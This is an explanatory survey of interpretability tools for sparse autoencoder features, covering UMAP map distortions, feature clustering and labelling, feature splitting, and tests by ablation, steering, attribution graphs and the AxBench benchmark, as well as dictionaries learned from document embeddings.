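| SAE Semantic Explorer | About 65,000 per layer of Gemma 2 2B, filtered by concept | Feature directions | UMAP beside a ball mapper graph |

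### How UMAP distorts neighbourhoods

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is the standard way to draw these maps. It reduces vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions to points on a plane, and it starts by finding each point's k nearest neighbours. It then gives each neighbour a link strength, for which Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, set out the formula:

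p = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. UMAP sets the scale σ separately for each point so that the k strengths add up to log₂ k. It then adjusts the points' positions on the plane to match the strengths as closely as possible.

The formula explains one of UMAP's main distortions. If a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, its link strengths are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30 instead, σ is ten times larger and the strengths are the same. The link strengths therefore give UMAP little basis for drawing the second group more spread out than the first.

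Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, demonstrated this with two clusters of 500 points, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other. UMAP drew them at similar sizes and densities. The original data had two dimensions, so a perfect map was possible and UMAP caused the distortion. *ScaleMAP*, a 2026 paper on preserving density, reports that UMAP drew three shapes of equal extent at sizes proportional to the number of points in them, and that it greatly shortened a sparse bridge between two clusters. On a feature map, then, an island may be large only because it contains many features, and a chain of features linking two subjects may almost disappear.

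UMAP can also place neighbours far apart. Yan and colleagues found that it separated two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the full space. The layout changes from one run to the next. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that the orientation of a UMAP plot and the distances between its groups have no meaning.

Biologists disagree about whether such plots are worth making. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, concluded that the distortion makes them counterproductive for exploring data. They showed that a method which forces cells into the outline of an elephant preserved some distance relationships as well as UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected that it measured only distances. They found that fewer than 40 per cent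 of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on a UMAP plot were among its true ten nearest. However, the neighbours on the plot were of the same cell type more than 90 per cent of the time, a higher rate than on the elephant plot.

If feature maps behave similarly, they are a reasonable guide to a feature's general subject but are poor at showing which other features are closest to it. Lause and colleagues recommend using a map to form hypotheses and then checking them in the original space. Some Neuronpedia pages make this easy by listing the features with the highest cosine similarity to the one displayed, a comparison that involves no flattening.

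### Clusters and levels for large maps

ConceptViz groups 16,384 features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user has zoomed in, because a plot with a label for every feature would be unreadable. The average cluster has about 1,640 features at the coarsest level and 180 at the finest. Hexagonal bins replace individual points to reduce clutter, and smaller clusters have colours close to those of the larger clusters they belong to. A red pin marks the position of the user's query.

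To name a cluster, ConceptViz treats all its labels as one document and scores each word by how common it is there and how few other clusters use it:

score = (share of the cluster's words) × log(number of clusters / number of clusters containing the word)

A word that occurs in all ten clusters scores zero, because log 1 is 0. The five highest-scoring words become the cluster's name. These names summarize labels, which in turn summarize examples, and each step can lose information. In one of the system's demonstrations, three other features that fired on superhero names were in clusters named "technical", "medical" and "scientific".

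ConceptViz helps users catch poor labels. For a sample of texts, it plots each text's rank by a feature's activation against its rank by similarity to the feature's label. If the label is good, the points lie near the diagonal. A text with high activation but low similarity suggests that the label is too narrow, and the reverse suggests that the label covers things the feature doesn't respond to. When many points are off the diagonal, the feature's position on the map is also suspect, because it is based on the same label.

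Concept Explorer reduces clutter by showing only a selection of features at first. It uses HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP, to select representative points called landmarks. HUMAP calculates UMAP's link strengths and turns them into probabilities for a random walk. In the example above, strengths of 1, 0.41 and 0.17 become probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. After many walks, the most visited points become the landmarks of the next level up. Two landmarks count as similar if the neighbourhoods they represent overlap. The process can repeat to produce further levels.

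When the user selects some landmarks, HUMAP draws the features from the level below that those landmarks represent. To keep users oriented as they zoom, Marcílio-Jr and colleagues start the new layout from the positions of the points already on display. An older method, HSNE, computes each new layout without using the previous one, so groups can move or change their relationships.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler labelled the SmolLM2 features with GPT-5 mini, embedded the labels, and explored the embeddings. One region contained features for punctuation, including feature 12378 for full stops at the ends of sentences and feature 22970 for boundaries between sentences or clauses. Within it they found a small group for dashes and list markers, which they describe as rare. Concept Explorer identifies rare concepts by their distance from dense groups, the small number of features their landmarks represent,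 and the dissimilarity of their labels. These criteria do not measure how often a concept occurs in text, so common marks such as dashes can count as rare.

Another landmark represented 20 features for symbols and markers, and opened into subgroups for programming symbols, list separators, and placeholders such as empty double angle brackets. The last subgroup is probably, at least in part, an artefact of the labelling. The prompt to GPT-5 mini marked each active token with double angle brackets, and 16 of the 21 labels in the "Markers" category in the paper's appendix describe text in double angle brackets. The label for feature 16758 even describes it as responding to this formatting rather than to any particular meaning. It seems likely that the labelling model treated the researchers' highlighting as part of the text, and that the map then grouped the mislabelled features into a convincing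 cluster. A map based on the features' directions would not have grouped them on this basis.

### Concept sets and ball mapper graphs

Yan and colleagues doubt that showing every feature is useful, since many are poor or respond to several unrelated things. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts instead. One list, THINGSplus, has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as mammals and food. The other, compiled with a language model's help, has 1,683 academic topics in eight disciplines. For each concept, the tool searches Neuronpedia's labels and keeps the features with a similarity above 0.5. A bar chart shows how many concepts have a match in each layer, and users can compare categories by the number of features they share.

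Lowering the threshold adds features with looser matches to the map and lengthens the bars, while raising it can make a concept disappear from a layer. A feature with a bad label will be missing from the map at any sensible threshold.

The selected features appear in a UMAP plot and, beside it, in a ball mapper graph, which does not depend on flattening the data. *Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019) introduced the method. The program picks a point as a centre and draws a ball of a chosen radius around it. It repeats this with points that no ball covers yet, until every point is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node of the graph, and a link joins two nodes if their balls share a data point.

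Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the radius is 1. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) uses closed balls, so a point at a distance of exactly 1 counts as inside. Taking the points in order gives centres at 0, 2 and 6:

| Centre | Points in the ball |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 6 |

The balls around 0 and 2 share the point 1, so the graph links them. The ball around 6 has no links. The graph fairly summarizes the data, a group of four points and an outlier.

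The graph depends on the choice of centres and the radius. If the program starts at 3, its ball covers 2 and 3. The next centres could be 0, whose ball covers 0 and 1, and 6. No two balls share a point, so the same data now produces three isolated nodes. With a radius of 3 and centres at 0 and 6, both balls contain 3, and the outlier joins the group. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) therefore advises computing the graph for a range of radii and several orderings of the data. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) treats ball mapper as a baseline for the geometry of the data, not as the truth about its shape.

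SAE Semantic Explorer sets a starting radius from the distribution of cosine distances between features. To keep nodes readable, it then reduces the radius by 10 per cent at a time until no ball holds more than five features. Users can change these settings, but the defaults tend to produce small nodes and fewer links.

These choices affect how to interpret several of the findings. With the THINGSplus concepts, the UMAP plot is dense in the early layers, separates into two large clusters in the middle layers, and comes together again in the deeper ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model moves from general representations to specialised ones and then integrates them. But each layer has its own UMAP layout and its own set of retrieved features, and either could partly explain the two clusters. The ball mapper graph instead shows many smaller clusters in the middle layers, and their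 number depends on the radius. The pattern is weaker for the academic topics, whose features stay relatively close together across the layers.

The comparison between food and electronic devices is better supported. In both displays, the features for these categories are scattered and mixed in layer 0 and form clearer groups by layer 25. The two methods show the same pattern despite having different weaknesses, and neither uses the labels to position features, although the labels did determine which features counted as food.

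Searching for "fox" returns features about Fox News across layers. This is a plausible match for the word, but the concept list includes "fox" as an animal. Yet the nearest neighbour in the ball mapper graph is a feature for "wolf". The Fox News feature may also respond to foxes, in which case its label is too narrow. Alternatively, the graph, which contains only features matching the concept list, may have nothing closer to a television channel than an animal with a related name. The feature's activating examples would help to decide between these explanations.

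The graph also suggests connections between subjects. In layer 23, one node on the border between food and animals contains features for sugar, honey and bees. Elsewhere, a path of overlapping balls leads from computer science to mathematics. Each step on such a path joins fairly similar features, but the features at the two ends may have little in common, and using balls with a slightly smaller radius could break the path.

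### Feature splitting

Maps often show several features with almost the same meaning close together. One cause is feature splitting, in which a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several more specific features in a larger dictionary for the same network. For Anthropic's one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features has a single feature for base64 text, while a dictionary of 4,096 has three. One fires mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features becomes two features at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

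To see splitting on a map, a user needs to plot the directions from several dictionaries together. Anthropic's researchers did this for three dictionaries of the one-layer model and found tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and other contexts, with broad features near their narrower relatives. Features from a small dictionary can merge as well as divide in a larger one, so the pattern isn't always a simple tree. Some features in a larger dictionary are new rather than the result of a split. For example, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the larger Claude dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

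Splitting is harder to recognise on a map of labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list several SmolLM2 features with labels that amount to "full stops at the ends of sentences". These could be split features that fire in different kinds of text, with labels too brief to include the difference, or different features that the labelling model failed to distinguish. The positions of the labels can't show which explanation is right.

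UMAP tends to give more room to groups with more points, so a subject that splits into many features will probably look larger on the map, even if the network doesn't use it more often.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting without a map. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. A large improvement from adding a feature suggests that the concept is split across features. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, adding a second feature made the classifier much better at recognising words that begin with L, because one feature fires on lower-case "l" and the other on capital "L". This kind of split does little harm, since both features are easy to find and understand.

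Researchers disagree about what splitting means. Anthropic's researchers conjectured that the narrow features are closer to the network's real ones, and that a small dictionary merges them because it has too few entries to represent them separately. The opposing view is that the network combines a few basic features, and the autoencoder learns narrow features for their combinations because doing so reduces its sparsity penalty, as in the earlier Golden Gate Bridge example. If the second view is right, a crowded region of a map partly reflects the autoencoder's training.

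Chanin and colleagues found a related problem, which they call absorption, in every language-model dictionary they tested. In one dictionary, feature 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which represents the word "short", fires instead and also carries the information about the first letter.

They reproduced absorption in a toy model with four concepts whose directions were at right angles to one another. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the autoencoder learned a direction for the narrow concept that was the sum of both. This sum is 45 degrees from the broad concept's direction, although the true directions are 90 degrees apart. A map of the learned directions would therefore place the two features closer together than the concepts are in the network.

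## Evidence from intervention: testing what a feature does

Activating examples and maps can show that a feature fires on a concept, but not that the network uses the feature to process that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes this point with a toy network whose true features the researchers knew in advance. One autoencoder matched these features with perfect precision, but the paper treats the match as only a correlation. A learned direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when the concept is present.

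A claim about use needs an experiment, and feature browsers offer three kinds. Typing new text changes the input and shows whether the feature responds. Ablation and steering change the feature itself and show whether the output responds. (Researchers make similar edits to image networks and to document embeddings.)

### Typing new text

When a user types a sentence, the browser runs it through the network and the encoder and shows the feature's strength on each token. If the feature fires where its label predicts, this supports the label with text that wasn't used to write the label. If the feature stays at zero there, the label may be too broad, or the sentence may lack context that the feature depends on. Neither result shows how the network uses the feature.

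ConceptViz's activation-similarity matrix can help users choose which sentences to try. It plots each passage's activation against its embedding's similarity to the label. A passage in the upper left activates the feature strongly but has little to do with the label. When the user selects a region of the plot, ConceptViz lists the tokens that activated the feature most there, and the user can open the full sentences.

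Li and colleagues demonstrate this with feature 983 in layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The matrix mostly supported the label, but one point in the upper left came from a passage in which "plant" meant a factory. When the user typed new text containing the word, the activations suggested that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant", which usually has its botanical meaning. The label described the subject of the examples rather than the word they shared.

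An outlying point is only a reason to read the passage, because the matrix depends on the embedding model as well as the label. A long passage that mentions a plant once could have a low similarity score even with a perfect label.

In the other case, the user started from feature 6610 in layer 11, labelled "references to superhero characters and their narratives". It fired strongly on superhero names in typed prompts. The user selected names such as "Superman" and "Batman" and asked for other features highly active on the same tokens. One result, feature 12945, fired on many unrelated subjects. Feature 9638 seemed more relevant because it was close to 6610 on the map and its top tokens concerned heroic films.

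The user typed more names and found a difference between the two features. Feature 9638 fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises. This is plausible, but it rests on a handful of names, and Hercules could also count as a franchise character because Disney made a film about him. A firmer test would use a longer list and check every name against both features.

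### Ablation

Ablation and steering both edit an activation and let the remaining layers run as usual. The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is imperfect, so Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the leftover part, e = x − x̂, and adds it back after the edit. Whatever the dictionary failed to capture then stays as it was. Since the decoder simply adds up directions, changing feature j from strength z_j to a new strength z′_j gives:

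x′ = x + (z′_j − z_j) d_j

where d_j is the feature's direction. Ablation sets z′_j to zero:

x′ = x − z_j d_j

Setting z_j to zero is informative only on text that activates the feature, because z_j is already zero on other text. If the output changes as expected from the feature's label, the feature was probably necessary for that behaviour on that kind of text.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used ablation to check the lists of raised tokens on feature pages. Using the weights alone, they picked out features whose top tokens form a coherent group, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. They then ablated up to 100 such features per layer in two larger models, each on the passage that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change was between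 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with between 0.02 and 0.13 for features that fired at the same position but had no coherent tokens. Some gap was likely because the researchers had selected features that point towards particular tokens, but the result confirms that the list reflects a real effect for such features.

A null result is harder to interpret. Goodfire often found "echo" features that fire on similar inputs, and it frequently had to suppress more than one of them to prevent a behaviour. Its researchers suggest that later layers may also restore a removed feature, which they call self-repair.

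The feature may also have an effect that the user isn't measuring. Attention determines which earlier tokens a language model draws information from, and Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect this selection. In the median pair, removing a feature with a strong effect on attention changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched comparison feature. Such a feature could matter a great deal even if its output tokens had no recognisable theme.

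Positive results need a baseline too, because disturbing almost any active feature can change an answer. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) intervened on features in multiple-choice questions and compared selected features with random active ones. Intervening on the selected features corrected wrong answers only 0.13 percentage points more often. It also shifted the model's preference between answers slightly more, but after the researchers adjusted for the size and context of the interventions, this difference held at only one of two prompt positions and disappeared when they pooled the two.

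### Steering

Steering usually adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

x′ = x + α d_j

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. A variant called clamping fixes the feature at strength α on every token, so that x′ = x + (α − z_j) d_j. If the expected behaviour appears, the direction was sufficient to produce it in that context. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the intervention may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature, so it doesn't show how the behaviour arises on ordinary text.

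ConceptViz shows the text generated at several feature strengths side by side. For the plant feature, the user entered "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Raising the feature produced more botanical vocabulary, and suppressing it moved the text towards surroundings and emotions. This supports a link to vegetation, but the prompt was already about a garden, so the test couldn't show whether the feature also promotes the industrial sense of "plant". A prompt set in a factory would have been more informative. For the superhero feature, the prompt "My favorite hero is" led to names such as "Dr. Strange" at high strength and to more general characters at lower strength.

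When steering has no effect, the push may have been too weak. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest steering strength (α) that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, trying values up to 20 on features related to refusal. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, successful features needed an α between 2 and 10, and 12 per cent of the features tested never reached the threshold. In layer 36 of the 9B model, 46 per cent failed to reach it. A strong push in the opposite direction made refusals drop substantially, so these features did affect refusal.

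The sign of the steering also matters. In one check for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a learned direction pointed almost opposite to the true feature. Steering with the wrong sign pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU removed the change, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

Khan and colleagues also found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tend to need less force to steer. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds about 5 units along the other. Successful steering may therefore depend partly on features the user never selected, which is a problem for anyone using it to confirm one feature's label.

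### Steering panels in public tools

Goodfire's interface, released in September 2024, let people chat with Llama 3 8B while changing its features. The feature dictionary covered layer 19 and was learned from a large collection of chatbot conversations. To suggest features to change, the tool computed each feature's effect on the next token's logit minus the average logit, using the sensitivity of that difference to the feature. It summed these sensitivities over all the tokens so far and listed the features with the highest totals. Users could set a feature anywhere between its highest recorded strength and the negative of that value.

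This method selects features by their estimated effect on the current reply, whereas a label search selects them by description. The difference mattered because, Goodfire reports, some features were easy to steer while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The company conjectures that the network spreads some features over several layers, so an edit at layer 19 reaches only part of them. Many of the most influential features also fired on punctuation or special formatting tokens. The labelling model tended to describe those tokens and miss the information about the context that the features carried there.

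Goodfire's interface is no longer available, but Neuronpedia still offers steering. A user can choose a feature, set its strength and compare the steered output with the normal one. This is convenient for exploring, but a user who tries a few hand-picked prompts and strengths sees only a small sample of the feature's possible effects.

### Attribution graphs

The tests described so far change one feature and observe the output, but they don't show what happens in between. For a single prompt, an attribution graph traces how features influence one another and eventually the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

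Each layer of a language model typically has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model built from features that people can inspect. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was very confident.

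A local replacement model is built to study a single prompt. It adds back the transcoder's errors and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. Its output on that prompt therefore matches the original model's exactly. Because the match is guaranteed by construction, it doesn't show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the candidate output tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the weight:

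A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. A feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.2 contributes 0.6 to its target. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature fires if the total passes its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them. If much of the influence on an answer starts at error nodes, the graph has probably missed an important part of the mechanism.

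Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses only 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so users group similar features by hand and label the groups.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free library that builds and displays these graphs for open models and lets users intervene on their features. Neuronpedia runs it in a web page, so users don't need to program. They can click a node to see its strongest inputs and outputs beside the examples that activate it, and can pin nodes to build a smaller diagram.

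One of their examples asks Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first works out the state. To test this, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30. This is much better evidence than some other wrong answer would have been, because the graph predicted "Sacramento". But the changes were far outside the normal range, so they show that these features can control the answer, not how much they usually contribute.

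In another example, suppressing features for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

The basic graphs don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of interventions usually agreed broadly with their graphs, with some deviations. Combining graphs for many prompts into one account of a task remains an open problem. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint effort by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode to replicate and extend this work on Neuronpedia.

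### AxBench and the replies to it

Individual examples can't show how often steering works for a feature chosen by its label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sampling 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four Gemma 2 dictionaries, two each for the 2B and 9B models.

In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. The researchers chose the best strength on half the instructions and scored the other half. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

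score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A model therefore scores zero if its output constantly mentions the concept but does not follow the instruction.

The detection test used passages that a language model wrote with or without the concept, including difficult cases in which a related word has another meaning. The test's score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

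| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tune a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, by label | Use the feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
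| SAE, by examples | Use the feature that best separates labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Train a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | – |

SAE features did badly at both detection and steering compared with methods that take little compute to train once someone has labelled data. In the two SAE rows, choosing features with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Linear probes also detect concepts very well but hardly steer at all. A feature that reliably fires on a concept is evidently not always a good way to produce it.

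Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, because Neuronpedia's tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. AxBench therefore tests a feature and its label together. That seems a fair test for people using a browser, who have to choose features by their labels, but it may underrate the dictionary.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the main problem is choosing features by what activates them. They give each feature an input score, the share of its most activating tokens that also appear in its list of raised tokens. Its output score measures whether steering actually promotes the tokens on that list. They steer on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the vocabulary size, they compute:

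P = (1 − r/V) × p

A feature's output score is P with steering minus P without steering. High input scores are common in early layers and high output scores are common in late layers, but few features score high on both.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". This fits a feature that records which word the model has just processed, though a user who expected steering to produce "primary" would count it as a failure. Feature 8827 in layer 22, by contrast, has an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering produces a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

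On AxBench's 9B tasks, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 gave scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Part of the improvement came from the rerun, which gave 0.293 and 0.387 before any filtering. The filter improved those scores by about 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. It also dropped the concepts whose features failed it, whereas the rival methods were tested on all of them. Prompting still scored far higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

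Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by how much of each post activated the feature. After further filtering, they kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which suggests that better labels make it possible to find useful features without it. They also found that AxBench's judge sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that was clearly about the concept.

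*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and suggests including related split features. The replies to AxBench make a good case that it underestimated what well-chosen features can do, but they don't show that a typical feature found through a label search will work. It matters less that steering loses to prompting if the goal is to test a label, because a prompt controls the model without revealing anything about a particular feature.

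### Why a vivid demonstration isn't enough

In the best-known steering demonstration, Golden Gate Claude (2024), Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Amplifying a feature for San Francisco's tourist sights might have had the same effect, so steering alone could not show that the feature was specific to the bridge. The examples that activated the feature supported that narrower label. People who prepare demonstrations also choose the feature, the prompt and the steering strength, often after trying many combinations.

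Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that the effect of steering a feature can depend heavily on the strength used. Top examples for feature 26221 in a dictionary for Qwen3 1.7B suggested that it represents disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature should have produced more of them, but at a strength of 1,000 there were none. At 500, the model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Suppressing a Gemma 2 2B feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimer with a collective "we". In both cases, testing at a single strength would have missed part of the feature's effect.

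Testing features one at a time can also hide their roles. The researchers suppressed three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled them with placeholder text. To check that this wasn't just due to a large disturbance, they pushed activations equally far in random directions. A strict test flagged placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

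Random pushes still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The usual automatic checks test for loops and very short answers, so they can miss this kind of damage. In some of the steered conditions, they detected no degeneration even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

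## Case reports from document embeddings

The feature browsers described so far mostly show what a language model computes at each token. A dictionary can also be learned from embeddings that represent each document as one vector. Most of its features are topics, such as the cosmic microwave background, or properties of a text, such as humour. Users often want to learn about the collection of documents rather than the network that embedded them.

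Claims about a document collection are easier to check than claims about how a network works, because anyone can go back to the documents and count instead of having to intervene on the network.

### A dictionary of scientific abstracts

The embedding autoencoders mentioned earlier come from *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, one of the first studies of this kind. The researchers embedded 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts with an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. They trained separate autoencoders for the two fields and focused on three sizes: 3,072 features with 16 active per abstract, 6,144 with 32, and 9,216 with 64. These dictionaries are much smaller than those for large language models, and none had any dead features by the end of training.

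GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. Most of the published examples are topics, such as "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" or "X-ray reflection spectra". But one astronomy feature responds to papers that criticise or refute a theory, whatever the theory is. Its top abstracts cast doubt on claims about string theory, star clusters and dark matter. These abstracts share little vocabulary, so they would be hard to find as a group with a keyword search.

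A second model used the labels to predict where features were active, and the median correlation between its predictions and the features' actual activity was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. A workshop abstract on the same work, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports that such scores are higher than those for SAEs trained on language-model activations. This comparison may overstate the advantage of embeddings, because abstracts from one field are much more uniform than the text a language model processes.

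Embeddings also reflect wording, which can mislead. The researchers compared the astronomy and computer science dictionaries and found ten pairs of features with almost the same direction but little shared meaning. One pair is "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". In the largest astronomy dictionary, the features closest to one for luminous blue variables (LBVs) included Lyman break galaxies (LBGs) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models, perhaps only because the acronyms look alike.

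The researchers built SAErch.ai, a browser for the dictionaries. Its feature pages resemble those for language models, with the top five abstracts, a histogram of activations, and lists of features that tend to occur together. Its search page, which is more unusual, returns ten papers for a query and shows a slider for each feature that the query activates. For example, a search for "measurable signatures of stochasticity in star formation in galaxies" activates features for star formation and stochastic processes, but also "Signature change in cosmology", a different subject that was probably activated by the word "signatures". A user who notices this can turn the feature down and search again.

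### Feature families

Feature splitting, described earlier, relates dictionaries of different sizes. Within a single dictionary, the researchers also found what they call feature families, each with a broad parent feature and several narrower children. In astronomy, for example, a machine learning family includes features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis.

The method uses only features with good label scores. For each pair, it computes

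link(i, j) = C_ij / f_i

where C_ij is the number of abstracts that activate both features and f_i is the number that activate feature i. If a feature for Gaussian processes fires on 100 abstracts, and the machine learning feature fires on 80 of those, the link is 0.8. The program drops links below 0.1. From the rest it builds a maximum spanning tree, which joins the features through their strongest links without forming loops. It then points each link from the more common feature to the rarer one and follows the arrows down from each feature that has none pointing to it. Removing the parents and repeating the process, three rounds in all, reveals smaller families inside the larger ones. Finally, the program removes near-duplicates, meaning families that share more than 60 per cent of their combined members.

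The typical family has five to seven features. In a clean hierarchy, children should occur with their parent but seldom with one another. The astronomy families fit this pattern well. Their median ratio of parent-child to child-child co-occurrence was between about 7 and 12, depending on the dictionary. For computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method itself produces some of this pattern, because it forms families from features that occur together.

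GPT-4o wrote a description of each family, and the researchers scored each description much as they had scored single labels. Only 23 to 41 per cent of features belonged to a family that scored well, and the low-scoring families seemed mostly spurious. SAErch.ai draws each family as a graph, with larger circles for more common features and stronger colours for better label scores. The graph is useful for seeing which subjects share papers in this collection, but it is weaker evidence about how the embedding model organises concepts, since a different set of papers could produce different families.

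### Editing a search query

Moving a feature's slider in SAErch.ai adds the feature's direction, multiplied by the change in its strength, to the query's embedding. Steering edits an activation in the same way. SAErch.ai then ranks papers by their cosine similarity to the edited embedding.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with "star formation" along the first and "black holes" along the second. The query is (0.8, 0.6). Paper A, at (0.96, 0.28), is mostly about star formation, and paper B, at (0.6, 0.8), is more about black holes. B ranks first, with a similarity of 0.96 against 0.94 for A. If the user lowers "black holes" from 0.6 to 0.1, the query becomes (0.8, 0.1), and A ranks first, with 0.99 against 0.69 for B.

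To test such edits, the researchers used 50 literature searches in each field. For each search, they set one active feature to zero, raised one inactive feature, and compared the ten papers found before and after. They gave both lists to a language model, which had to pick the altered features from five options. As a baseline, another model rewrote the query in words to have the same effect. When the new query had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, feature edits gave about 20 per cent higher accuracy than rewriting.

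So the edits have a recognisable effect on the results, but the experiment didn't test whether they help people find better papers. The researchers picked features at random from those with the best labels, and a language model judged the lists, not a person with something to look up. They also tried changing whole families of features at once. Lowering a family worked better than rewriting the query, but raising one didn't, perhaps because someone who wants more on a general subject doesn't want more on every subtopic.

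### Editing text and filtering collections

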